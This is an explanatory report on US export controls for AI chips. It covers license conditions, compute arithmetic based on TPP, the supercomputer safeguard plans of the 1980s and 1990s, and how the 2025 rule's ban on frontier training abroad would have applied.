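# Restricting and verifying what buyers may train on exported AI chips

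## What an export license can control, and how training is measured

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian goods that also have military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. Since October 2022, those goods have included the most powerful AI processors, such as Nvidia's H100. The government's permission, called an export license, determines who gets a chip and can also set conditions that apply after delivery. For instance, it can bar the buyer from training the largest AI models on the chips or renting them to customers in China. Someone then has to check whether the buyer is complying, and the evidence needed may also reveal details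 of its customers' business.

### How a license works

Whether an exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS lists controlled items under classification numbers, and the leading AI chips fall under 3A090. Listed items can go to some destinations without a license, and standing exceptions cover some other shipments. A data center operator can also apply to become a validated end user. If BIS approves, the operator can receive chips under fixed conditions without a license for each shipment. The rules are strictest for countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), which include China. The chip rules usually treat Macau the same way.

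*Part 750* of BIS's export regulations describes how BIS reviews license applications. BIS examines the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence on them. It can refer the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, they can escalate the dispute through three interagency bodies and finally to the President.

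The process should take at most 90 days, but the count can pause while officials ask the applicant to accept conditions, seek assurances from a foreign government, or run a pre-license check on the buyer's identity and reliability. If the buyer or its government prevents that check, BIS takes that into account in its decision.

A license covers only the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described. BIS states this on every license, according to its *Standard License Condition FAQs*. The applicant's account of what the chips are for therefore limits their use even before BIS adds any conditions. A false or misleading statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue. A license for hardware also caps the quantity and the dollar value.

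In an ordinary export, the exporter holds the license and is responsible for meeting its terms, except those directed at someone else. The exporter must give the conditions in writing to the parties they apply to and, if the license requires it, get a written acknowledgment. A server maker in California may therefore hold the license while the conditions on training bind a cloud company on another continent. Below, "licensee" means the party bound by the conditions, usually the foreign owner or operator of the chips, regardless of who formally holds the license.

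Licenses generally run for four years. Under BIS's rules, license-specific conditions stop binding a buyer once the same items could be exported under a license exception or without a license, though the buyer stays liable for earlier breaches. A later, looser rule can therefore lift the conditions on chips that are already installed.

If a license is breached, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice, and can order back a shipment still in transit. Revocation has much less effect on chips already running in a foreign data center, where the government has to rely on penalties and on the buyer's wish for more chips. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that when BIS warned companies in May 2025 about using certain Chinese AI chips, it listed imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges as penalties.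 US officials can also inspect goods abroad after delivery, though under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the reach of the regulations, they are to respect the host country's laws as far as possible.

Most AI chips are made outside the United States, mainly in Taiwan, and US law covers them through the foreign direct product rule. An item made abroad falls under the regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

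### Training, inference and rented computing power

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), explains how developers make one. They first design the arrangement of the operations and write it in code. At that stage the program's output is nearly meaningless. They then train the program by feeding it large quantities of data, measuring how good its outputs are, and adjusting the model weights, which are the numbers that decide how heavily each operation counts.

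Running the finished model to answer a question or write code is called inference, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. BIS treats the weights as the valuable part of the model because the designs and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. The weights are also stored as a file, so anyone who copies it can run the model on suitable chips without paying for the training.

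Training and inference use the same chips. A company can use an H100 to answer customers' questions during the day and to train a model at night, so nobody can tell from the hardware alone whether its owner is obeying limits on training. But the two kinds of work use chips in different patterns. The largest training runs connect thousands of chips for weeks or months, while answering a single user's question occupies a small group of chips for seconds.

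Many users of AI chips rent them by the hour from data center operators, logging in remotely to run their own programs. This arrangement is called infrastructure as a service. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning was that no chip crosses a border when, for example, an engineer in Beijing logs in to a server in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule on remote access narrowed that position but did not abolish it.

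### Four things a government can restrict

A government can restrict possession of exported chips, the training done on them, the resulting weights, or the customers the operator serves. Each restriction requires different evidence.

Export controls have traditionally governed possession. The license specifies who may hold the chips and where, and an inspector checks compliance by finding and counting them. Counting reveals very little about what anyone does with the chips, which makes it the least intrusive check but also means it cannot verify how they are used.

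An inspector cannot verify a restriction on training, such as a license condition that forbids the buyer to train models above a certain size, by visiting the data center, because the servers look the same after a forbidden training run as before it. The inspector needs a record of the chips' activity over months. A detailed record would show how much computing each customer does, when, and perhaps what kind of model it is building. AI companies guard this information closely.

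Weights are harder to track than chips. An owner of chips has to account for any that go missing, but someone can steal or forward a copy of a weights file without removing the original. BIS controlled the weights of the largest unpublished models under a separate classification, ECCN 4E091, until it removed that entry in November 2026.

Restrictions on customers let the operator own chips and sell computing power to anyone except certain buyers. To check compliance, someone has to examine the customer list and find out who each customer is and who owns it, because a firm registered in Singapore may have a parent company in Shenzhen.

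None of the four controls can replace the others. A rule that covers only possession still lets a barred company rent the chips. A rule that covers only customers lets an approved operator train its own frontier model and publish the weights. A control on weights does not stop a foreign user from querying a model over the internet, since the weights never leave the owner's servers.

### TPP and the count of operations

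US chip rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The official text, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. By industry convention this step counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied, or in the longer one if they differ. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Some chips run faster on data with many zeros because they can skip them, but TPP excludes this speedup.

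A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 TPP with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. A chip with as little as 1,600 TPP also falls under the strictest category if its performance per square millimeter is high enough. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold.

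TPP measures a chip's speed, which stays the same however long the chip runs, while the number of operations in a training job grows as the job runs. The January 2025 controls on model weights were based on the number of operations and started at 10^26 training operations, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

The two measures also treat bit length differently. A chip that does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP at both, but a plain count of its operations rises twice as fast at 8 bits.

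To get from chips to training runs, one more formula is enough:

days of training = total operations / (number of chips × operations per chip per second × share of peak speed achieved × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. The calculation includes the share of peak because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips.

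An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. At 40 percent of that peak, 10,000 H100s together perform about 3.96 × 10^18 operations per second, or 3.42 × 10^23 per day. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 293 days. With 100,000 chips at the same efficiency, it would take about 29 days, although a larger cluster is harder to keep busy.

Training time depends heavily on the share of peak speed the chips reach. At 30 percent, the same 10,000 chips need 390 days, and at 50 percent they need 234. An outsider can count the chips and read their peak speed from a datasheet, but only the operator knows what share of it they reached. The outsider can still calculate a minimum time. At 100 percent of peak, 10,000 H100s need 117 days for 10^26 operations at 16 bits, so they cannot have completed such a run by themselves any faster. If the operator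 trained at 8 bits and doubled the speed, the minimum drops to about 59 days.

A cap on the number of chips, or on their combined TPP, therefore slows training without forbidding any particular model. Over four years, the usual life of a license, those 10,000 H100s could complete about five training runs of 10^26 operations, one after another.

### Rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The list leaves out measures specific to the United Arab Emirates.

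- 7 October 2022: BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them, for certain destinations.
- 25 October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip thresholds and extended the controls to more countries.
- 4 April 2024: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected and clarified the earlier rules.
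- 2 October 2024: BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers.
- 5 December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment.
- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide controls on AI chips and closed model weights.
- 16 January 2025: BIS published due diligence rules for chip factories and packaging companies, which it corrected in February.
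- 13 May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 30 September 2025: BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that they own by half or more; in November it suspended the change until 9 November 2026.
- 15 January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips bound for China and Macau.
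- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that a license requirement dating from 17 November 2023 still covers overseas subsidiaries of companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's remote-access rule took effect and removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

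## Supercomputers sold under safeguard plans in the 1980s and 1990s

The US government was attaching conditions to the use of exported supercomputers almost forty years before it wrote its first AI chip rules. The American company Cray Research began to introduce these machines in the mid-1970s. Weather services wanted them for forecasting, and weapons laboratories for simulating explosions. In *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, quoted a Department of Energy report on how much supercomputers had helped American warhead designers. A weapon from 1955 had needed 180 tests with high explosives, while one designed in the 1980s needed fewer than five. The agency doubted that a country needed supercomputers to build a bomb, since the United States had developed advanced weapons on far slower machines. Supercomputers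 were most useful to states that already had data from nuclear tests.

Japanese companies could build supercomputers by the early 1980s, so the United States could no longer restrict the supply alone. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments negotiated a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" for sales to every country except the United States, Japan and Canada (Johnston, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, 1998). Its guidelines were informal, and American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced them less strictly than the United States did. By 1991, according to a White House statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991), the two governments had agreed to consult before each export to a country that worried them, such as one outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Buyers there had to accept strict safeguards against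 misuse.

### The regulation's 36 conditions

BIS was then called the Bureau of Export Administration. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) set out 36 conditions, from which officials chose for each license. The buyer signed a plan accepting the chosen conditions. The buyer's government then certified that promise and undertook to tell Washington of any evidence that might undermine the safeguards. In shortened form, these were the conditions:

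1. The applicant guards the computer against diversion during shipment and avoids routes through Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.
2. Nobody re-exports the computer, or transfers it within the country, without the bureau's written permission.
3. The buyer uses it only for the activities that the license approves.
4. End users and end uses stay the same unless the bureau agrees to a change.
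5. Only software that supports the approved uses ships with the machine.
6. The buyer posts security personnel at the site.
7. The exporter stations representatives there, or keeps them readily available, to guide the security personnel.
8. The security personnel supervise the machine round the clock, inspect programs and output, stop suspicious runs, read the usage logs daily, keep them for at least a year, vet users and report breaches.
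9. The exporter's representatives attend key tasks, such as opening accounts, sampling data and certifying programs.
10. Both groups report monthly on usage and safeguards.
11. The computer stays in one secure building.
12. Nationals of the seven countries in condition 1 get no access without the bureau's permission, no passwords, no work done for them and no network links.
13. Security personnel limit physical access to the fewest people who can run and maintain the machine.
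14. Software on the machine admits only authorized users, detects intruders, limits and logs all usage, and separates program development from production.
15. Only the exporter's representatives can see or change the operating system's source code.
16. Security personnel change passwords often and unpredictably.
17. They can refuse anyone a password, and must refuse people whose work breaks the license conditions.
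18. Users who misuse passwords lose access.
19. The exporter's representatives install the password system.
20. Only they learn how to change that system.
21. The computer has no links to machines outside the center without permission.
22. Remote terminals also need permission, and get minimal computing resources and no direct access.
23. A separate processor screens data from outside before it enters the computer.
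24. The exporter does all maintenance.
25. Spare parts on site stay at a minimum, in an area that only the exporter's representatives can enter.
26. No technology for designing or producing the computer goes with it.
27. The buyer reports suspected violations to the exporter and to its own government.
28. The exporter reports them to the bureau, which can suspend the license or block spare parts.
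29. An independent consultant, acceptable to both governments and paid by the buyer, audits usage and safeguards every quarter.
30. A local steering committee, a security staff and a technical committee manage the machine. The technical committee includes an employee of the exporter and approves every account.
31. A buyer with many purposes, such as a university, sets up a peer review group that vets projects, sets computing limits for each and reports runs that exceed them.
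32. The buyer cooperates with inquiries after delivery and hands over its logs of usage and of access approvals.
33. At least once a year, on short notice, US officials or the exporter inspect the site, the programs, the data, the logs and the list of users.
34. Monthly processor time stays within the amount on the license.
35. If the US government requires it, the exporter gets remote electronic access to inspect work in progress and audit all jobs.
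36. The exporter supplies staff for a set period to manage, operate and safeguard the computer.

Condition 14 contained the main method for keeping forbidden programs off the machine. Users could write and test programs in development mode, and the security staff could inspect these programs. In production mode, users had the computer's full power but could not alter any program. Before a program moved from one mode to the other, the security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it served an approved use. The operating system then recorded how each production job behaved, which gave the staff a statistical profile of the program. They could use this profile to investigate unusual behavior, such as a weather model running for twice as long as usual.

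These checks exposed nearly everything a buyer did with the computer. Inspectors could read source code, input data and results, and the exporter's employees could watch from inside the building. The bureau usually accepted fewer safeguards from banks, insurers, reservation systems and similar businesses whose computers did no scientific work. It estimated that the paperwork took five minutes for each log and half an hour for each monthly report. Those estimates exclude the work of the guards, the exporter's staff and the quarterly auditor.

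### India's weather computer

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the summer monsoon. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1986) reported that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150 hours. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India, which had already exploded a nuclear device, would use the machine for defense work.

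After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986 on safeguards for a $15 million machine. The terms were secret, but the newspaper reported a widespread belief that Washington had dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be free to make surprise inspections. India had rejected both demands as infringements of its sovereignty. Its interest in a Japanese model also gave it some bargaining power. In November the United States and Japan had agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, though Washington soon complained that the Japanese were not following them.

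India preferred the two-processor version of the Cray X-MP, according to a 1987 news story that Sikh Heritage Education reproduces, but got the one-processor version. In November 1987 a minister, K. Natwar Singh, told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the Americans would release the X-MP/14 but not the higher-capacity X-MP/24 (the first digit is the number of processors). He said that both used identical processors and that the smaller machine met India's needs. Having one processor instead of two limited how much India could compute for any purpose, and enforcing that limit did not require inspecting its programs.

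The two governments had signed agreements in October 1987 on this sale and later computer exports, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Another minister told the Rajya Sabha (1988) that India had a contract with Cray by August 1988.

The computer went to the National Medium Range Weather Forecasting Centre in New Delhi. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research and kept it under "direct US security" until 1994. Americans therefore seem to have kept some role at the site, despite Washington's concessions on operators and surprise visits.

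Indian aeronautical engineers who asked to use the machine did not get access, and the Indian press complained of "American highhandedness". According to *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on the machine's history, Cray officials cited those complaints as evidence that the safeguards worked. The episode shows that the gatekeepers turned away people who asked openly, but detecting an authorized user who ran a missile calculation under the name of a weather program would have been much harder.

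A change in the American rules probably explains why the conditions ended in 1994. That February, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). It also added the principle, still in BIS's rules, that license conditions lapse once an item no longer needs an individual license. The Office of Technology Assessment put the X-MP's peak speed at roughly 235 MTOPS, and the new rule let most countries buy computers of up to 260 MTOPS without such a license. The rule does not mention India's machine, but these figures suggest that its conditions lapsed about six years after the contract because computers that fast had become ordinary.

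In 1990 Cray applied to sell India another supercomputer. After a long license review, the deal collapsed in 1993 when India built its own supercomputer, which it then marketed in competition with Cray. Trade groups called the case a horror story. According to Johnston, supporters of strict controls replied that the delay had slowed India's nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have built its own machine if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere. India's Param computers ran on American microprocessors. By 1998 US officials believed the Param machines reached about 2,000 MTOPS, more than eight times the X-MP's speed, but India would not let them test one.

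### American machines in China

Most later sales to China did not follow years of negotiation like India's. The Chinese Academy of Sciences acquired a Challenge XL, a system of about 32 linked processors, from the American company Silicon Graphics. Johnston writes that critics feared China could use it to design weapons, because nobody was adequately verifying how Chinese buyers used such machines. William Schneider, a trade official under President Reagan, told a Senate hearing that such checks on use had been routine for advanced exports to China in the 1980s, but that the government had since abandoned them.

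The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), Congress's audit agency, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that China received 77 high-performance computers between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licenses. Safeguard plans came only with licenses, so US officials had no right to see those machines' logs. China had also refused to let them visit the computers, though it reportedly agreed to visits in June 1998.

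### What monitoring could detect

The usage logs recorded who ran jobs, when, and how much system time they took. Separate access logs listed the projects and their stated purposes. An inspector could use the logs to check that every user had approval and that total system time stayed within the monthly allowance. A computer with one processor, like India's, has only 24 hours of processor time a day, so a hidden job had to leave a gap in the records or appear under another job's name.

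An inspector could not tell from the logs what a program calculated, and had to read the code and compare it with the data and results to find out. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that a user could easily conceal a job's purpose, and that the officials who visited foreign sites had no computer training for the task. GAO concluded that experts could verify use by analyzing a machine's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive.

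By 1998 the Commerce Department was doing little to monitor compliance with the safeguard plans. Its officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, that they had made no short-notice visits, and that they did no remote monitoring. They considered the plans ultimately the exporter's responsibility. When US officials did visit, they confirmed only that the computer was where it should be. Britain, Germany and France did not allow American inspectors, but made the visits themselves and passed on the results.

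Congress responded to reports of misdirected exports by requiring a visit for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to countries such as China, India and Russia. Commerce completed 104 of the 390 visits required for fiscal year 1998 exports and reported that all 104 were favorable, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. The visits could do little to establish how the computers were used, so the favorable results are mainly evidence that buyers had not moved them.

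Officials disagreed about whether a shared computer was easier or harder to police. When Cray sought to sell one to Israel, the Energy Department first opposed the sale, then supported it while opposing sales of smaller machines. It reasoned that university scientists working on a bomb were less likely to be caught if they used their own small computers. Cray also expected weapons designers to avoid exposing their data and software on an open network. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, a US official who opposed the sale countered that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access".

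The most prominent breach of the 1990s came to light in February 1997, when Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained several Silicon Graphics machines for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. No log or inspection had revealed the sale. Silicon Graphics had not applied for a license. It said the Russians had told it the computers were for environmental science, but a Commerce Department directory listed the customer as a nuclear weapons design facility. GAO reported that 17 computers had gone illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. Because these sellers bypassed the license system, the cases don't show whether a safeguard plan would have exposed forbidden work.

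### Why rising thresholds ended most of the regime

In 1988, Congress set the threshold for a supercomputer, for export purposes, at 160 million floating-point operations per second. The United States and Japan later agreed on 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), but by 1993 ordinary engineering workstations were fast enough to exceed that. The Clinton administration proposed raising the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. The Commerce Department had estimated that a 2,000 MTOPS threshold would free about $5 billion of computer exports a year from safeguards, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

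In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration abolished the supercomputer category and sorted countries into four tiers. The third included China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. Civilian buyers there could receive computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual license, while military and weapons-related buyers needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS. The exporter decided which kind of buyer it had. Approved licenses for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and most exports no longer came with a safeguard plan to monitor.

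The administration relied heavily on a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University, who argued that machines below 7,000 MTOPS would soon be impossible to control. Manufacturers were selling them in large numbers, often through resellers, and owners could add processors or link several computers without the maker's knowledge. GAO objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for this conclusion, and that the government had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines. GAO also found that foreign suppliers were not readily selling equivalent computers to those countries without restrictions.

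GAO had good reason to criticize the evidence, but advances in computing soon made the old limits impractical. In 1999 BIS said that American companies expected to sell single chips above 2,000 MTOPS within about a year, and that systems at the 1995 level would soon be available in the tens of thousands. According to GAO, the President announced in January 2002 that the threshold for countries such as China, India and Russia would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the supercomputer threshold of 1991.

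The government dropped MTOPS in 2006. The formula rated machines built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to specially built supercomputers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

Safeguard plans continued in a shorter form. The standard version in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* kept the bans on certain uses, the limits on remote access, the inspections and the two years of logs, but did not require resident vendor staff or a quarterly auditor. Most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate. The export regulations still included the requirement for a plan in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes them.

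### What a fleet of AI chips lacks

According to Johnston, early supercomputer controls worked because the machines were large, few in number and dependent on long-term vendor support. The Stanford researchers thought tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. A single order of AI chips can exceed the top of that range.

It also helped that the supercomputer was at a single site. Inspectors can likewise count 10,000 AI chips if they are all in one building, but monitoring what the chips are used for is harder. Every job on the Cray ran under an operating system whose source code the exporter could keep to itself. An AI data center has many servers running software the operator chooses, and one training job can spread across thousands of chips, so logs from a few servers would show only fragments of it.

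Vendor staff let the seller see how a supercomputer was used and gave it leverage over the buyer. They could maintain the machine, guard its spare parts and help certify its programs, and a buyer that broke the rules risked losing their support. Operators of AI data centers can run their chips without the manufacturer's employees in the building, so the main leverage left is the operators' desire for more chips.

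The work has also changed. A weather service runs much the same forecasting program every day, so staff can approve it once and watch for deviations from it. AI developers revise their code constantly, so certifying each program would delay their work and expose closely guarded code to inspectors.

Frontier training is easier to detect in one respect, because a run ties up a large fleet of chips for weeks or months, whereas a forbidden weapons calculation might have been a single job among many on a Cray. Work on that scale is hard to hide in an accurate account of the fleet's computation, which is why proposals for checking AI chips rely on such accounting and on sampling.

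## The January 2025 condition against training frontier models abroad

The supercomputer safeguard plans relied on people to approve each program before it ran. The condition that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote for AI chips in January 2025 let approved data center operators choose their own programs but barred them from training frontier models in most of the world. It is paragraph 7 of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, the guidelines for validated end users that accompanied the AI Diffusion Rule. Buyers in 18 allied countries had to sign a related promise about renting out their chips.

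BIS never enforced either one. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies then had to decide for themselves how much compliance risk to take. In November Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to determine whether the press release was itself a rule. Paragraph 7 was still in the published regulations in August 2026. Three months later BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, the classification for closed model weights that defined which models paragraph 7 covered. No operator ever had to comply with the condition, so the only evidence about it is its wording.

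### Why a cap on chips was not enough

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 allies: ten members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), along with the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under the existing strict controls. Everywhere else, BIS limited how much computing power buyers could have.

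A data center company that wanted a large number of chips in the third group of countries could apply to become a national validated end user, a status that covered one country at a time. BIS capped the total TPP that each such company could have installed in each country. For the first quarter of 2025 the cap was 633 million TPP. At 15,824 TPP for each H100, that came to:

633,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 40,000 H100s

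If the operator put all of them to work on one training run at 40 percent of peak speed, the run would take:

40,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 1.58 × 10^19 operations per second

1.58 × 10^19 × 86,400 ≈ 1.37 × 10^24 operations per day

10^26 / (1.37 × 10^24) ≈ 73 days

An operator that kept within the cap could therefore finish a frontier run in about ten weeks. The cap also rose every quarter until 2027, while the threshold for frontier training stayed at 10^26 operations:

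| Period | Cap (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 73 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 49 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 37 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 29 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 24 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 17 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 13 |
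| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 11 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 9 |

BIS probably set the caps in H100s and then converted them to TPP, since the numbers in the third column are round. It sized the caps to match clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind those it expected the most advanced models to need, rather than to put 10^26 operations out of reach. A developer could still train a frontier model on a smaller cluster, but it would take longer.

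Operators could also have pooled their chips. BIS allowed several national validated end users in one country, each with a full cap, and one company could hold approvals for several countries. Companies based in the listed countries could apply for universal status instead, which covered data centers in many countries under one approval. They could place at most 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the listed countries and at most 7 percent in any single unlisted country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For a company with a million H100s, 7 percent is 70,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 42 days.

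To make such a run take more than a year, BIS would have had to cap each operator at about 8,000 H100s. That cap would also have limited how many people the operator could serve with finished models. A condition on use let BIS approve much larger data centers and still forbid the activity that worried it most.

### Paragraph 7, clause by clause

Paragraph 7 bound the validated end user and "all subsidiary and parent entities", so an operator could not have a subsidiary do the forbidden training. An ordinary license condition applies to the exported goods, but this one applied to the company. Read literally, it covered training on any hardware the operator had, including chips it bought before the rule or from non-American suppliers. The owner of the chips applied for validated end user status, and if another company operated them, that company needed its own validated status. A customer that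 only rented time on the chips was not bound.

The first prohibition barred the operator from training a frontier model outside the listed countries. It is less clear whether this applied when a customer rented the chips and ran its own training code, because the paragraph does not define who is training. For example, an American developer might have rented a cluster from a validated operator in Malaysia to train a frontier model. If only the developer was training, the operator broke no rule. But the second prohibition treated training "as Infrastructure-as-a-Service" as something the operator itself does, and that reading would have barred the deal. That reading also fits BIS's stated aim of keeping the clusters that train the most advanced models in places with a low risk of diversion.

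The second prohibition barred the operator from renting out computing power for frontier training to any entity headquartered outside the listed countries, wherever the data center was. For example, a German operator could train a frontier model in Japan for a Canadian customer, but not in Germany for a Brazilian customer or in Brazil for any customer.

It seems that neither prohibition would have applied if a Brazilian company had trained its own model in a data center that BIS had approved it to own in Germany. Germany was a listed country, and there would have been no rental customer. Only the separate control on weights would have restricted sending the finished model to Brazil.

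The words "in whole or in part" set no minimum, so an operator that did even one percent of a frontier run in Malaysia broke the condition. The same paragraph made a large exception for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model to adapt it to a task or improve its behavior. Operators could fine-tune a frontier model anywhere outside the embargoed countries if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the allowance was 2.5 × 10^25, or about 18 days on 40,000 H100s. For one trained with 4 × 10^26, it was 10^26, equal to the threshold for a frontier model.

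Paragraph 7 also expressly let operators rent out chips for inference. BIS could authorize any training that the paragraph otherwise forbade, but the paragraph gave no criteria for deciding when to do so.

### The certificate for buyers in allied countries

A company headquartered and located in one of the 18 allied countries didn't need validated status to buy chips for use there. It could receive them under a license exception once the chips' future owner had signed a certificate, which covered all later shipments. The owner agreed not to send the chips to prohibited users or for prohibited uses, not to transfer them to companies from outside those countries, and not to rent them to such companies for training frontier models. The owner's training in its own country was unrestricted.

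The certificate described the barred customers more carefully than paragraph 7 did. It covered any entity that was headquartered or located outside the listed countries, or whose ultimate parent company was. Paragraph 7 mentioned only the customer's own headquarters. A firm headquartered in Dublin with a parent company in Singapore plainly fell under the certificate, but a validated operator could have argued that paragraph 7 allowed it as a customer.

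BIS also described the promise in two ways. Its explanation of the rule referred to rented access "sufficient to train" a frontier model, but the binding text, the certificate in the regulation, referred to access "for training" one. The binding wording is harder to check. An auditor could calculate from the rental contract whether the capacity was sufficient, but would need to know what the customer actually did to establish that the access was for training.

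Sellers had to obtain the certificate for every buyer but sent it to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative total of 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take about six months to perform 10^26 operations. The license exception did not require buyers to report afterward who rented the chips.

### Hard cases

Most disputes about paragraph 7 would have been about how to count training operations. The technical notes to ECCN 4E091 explain the count with a simple model that has N weights. Passing one piece of data forward through the model takes 2N operations, and working backward to calculate the adjustments to the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion pieces of data. The count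 includes both pre-training (the long first stage, in which the model learns from a broad body of data) and all later training.

If a customer splits one run equally among five operators, each performing 2 × 10^25 operations, the wording covers all five because each trains the model in part. But each operator sees only a job well below the threshold, one that would occupy 40,000 H100s for just 15 days, and may not know about the other four. The condition is even harder to apply when a run is split over time. For example, one company trains a model to 6 × 10^25 operations and passes the file to a second company, which adds another 6 × 10^25. The model was not yet a frontier model when the first company finished, so whether that company had trained part of one depended on what the second company did later.

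The fine-tuning allowance raised a similar problem near the threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but further training with 2 × 10^25 operations takes the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. The further training uses less than a quarter as many operations as the original training, but the allowance applied only when the original was a frontier model. The smaller model could therefore receive less further training abroad than a larger one.

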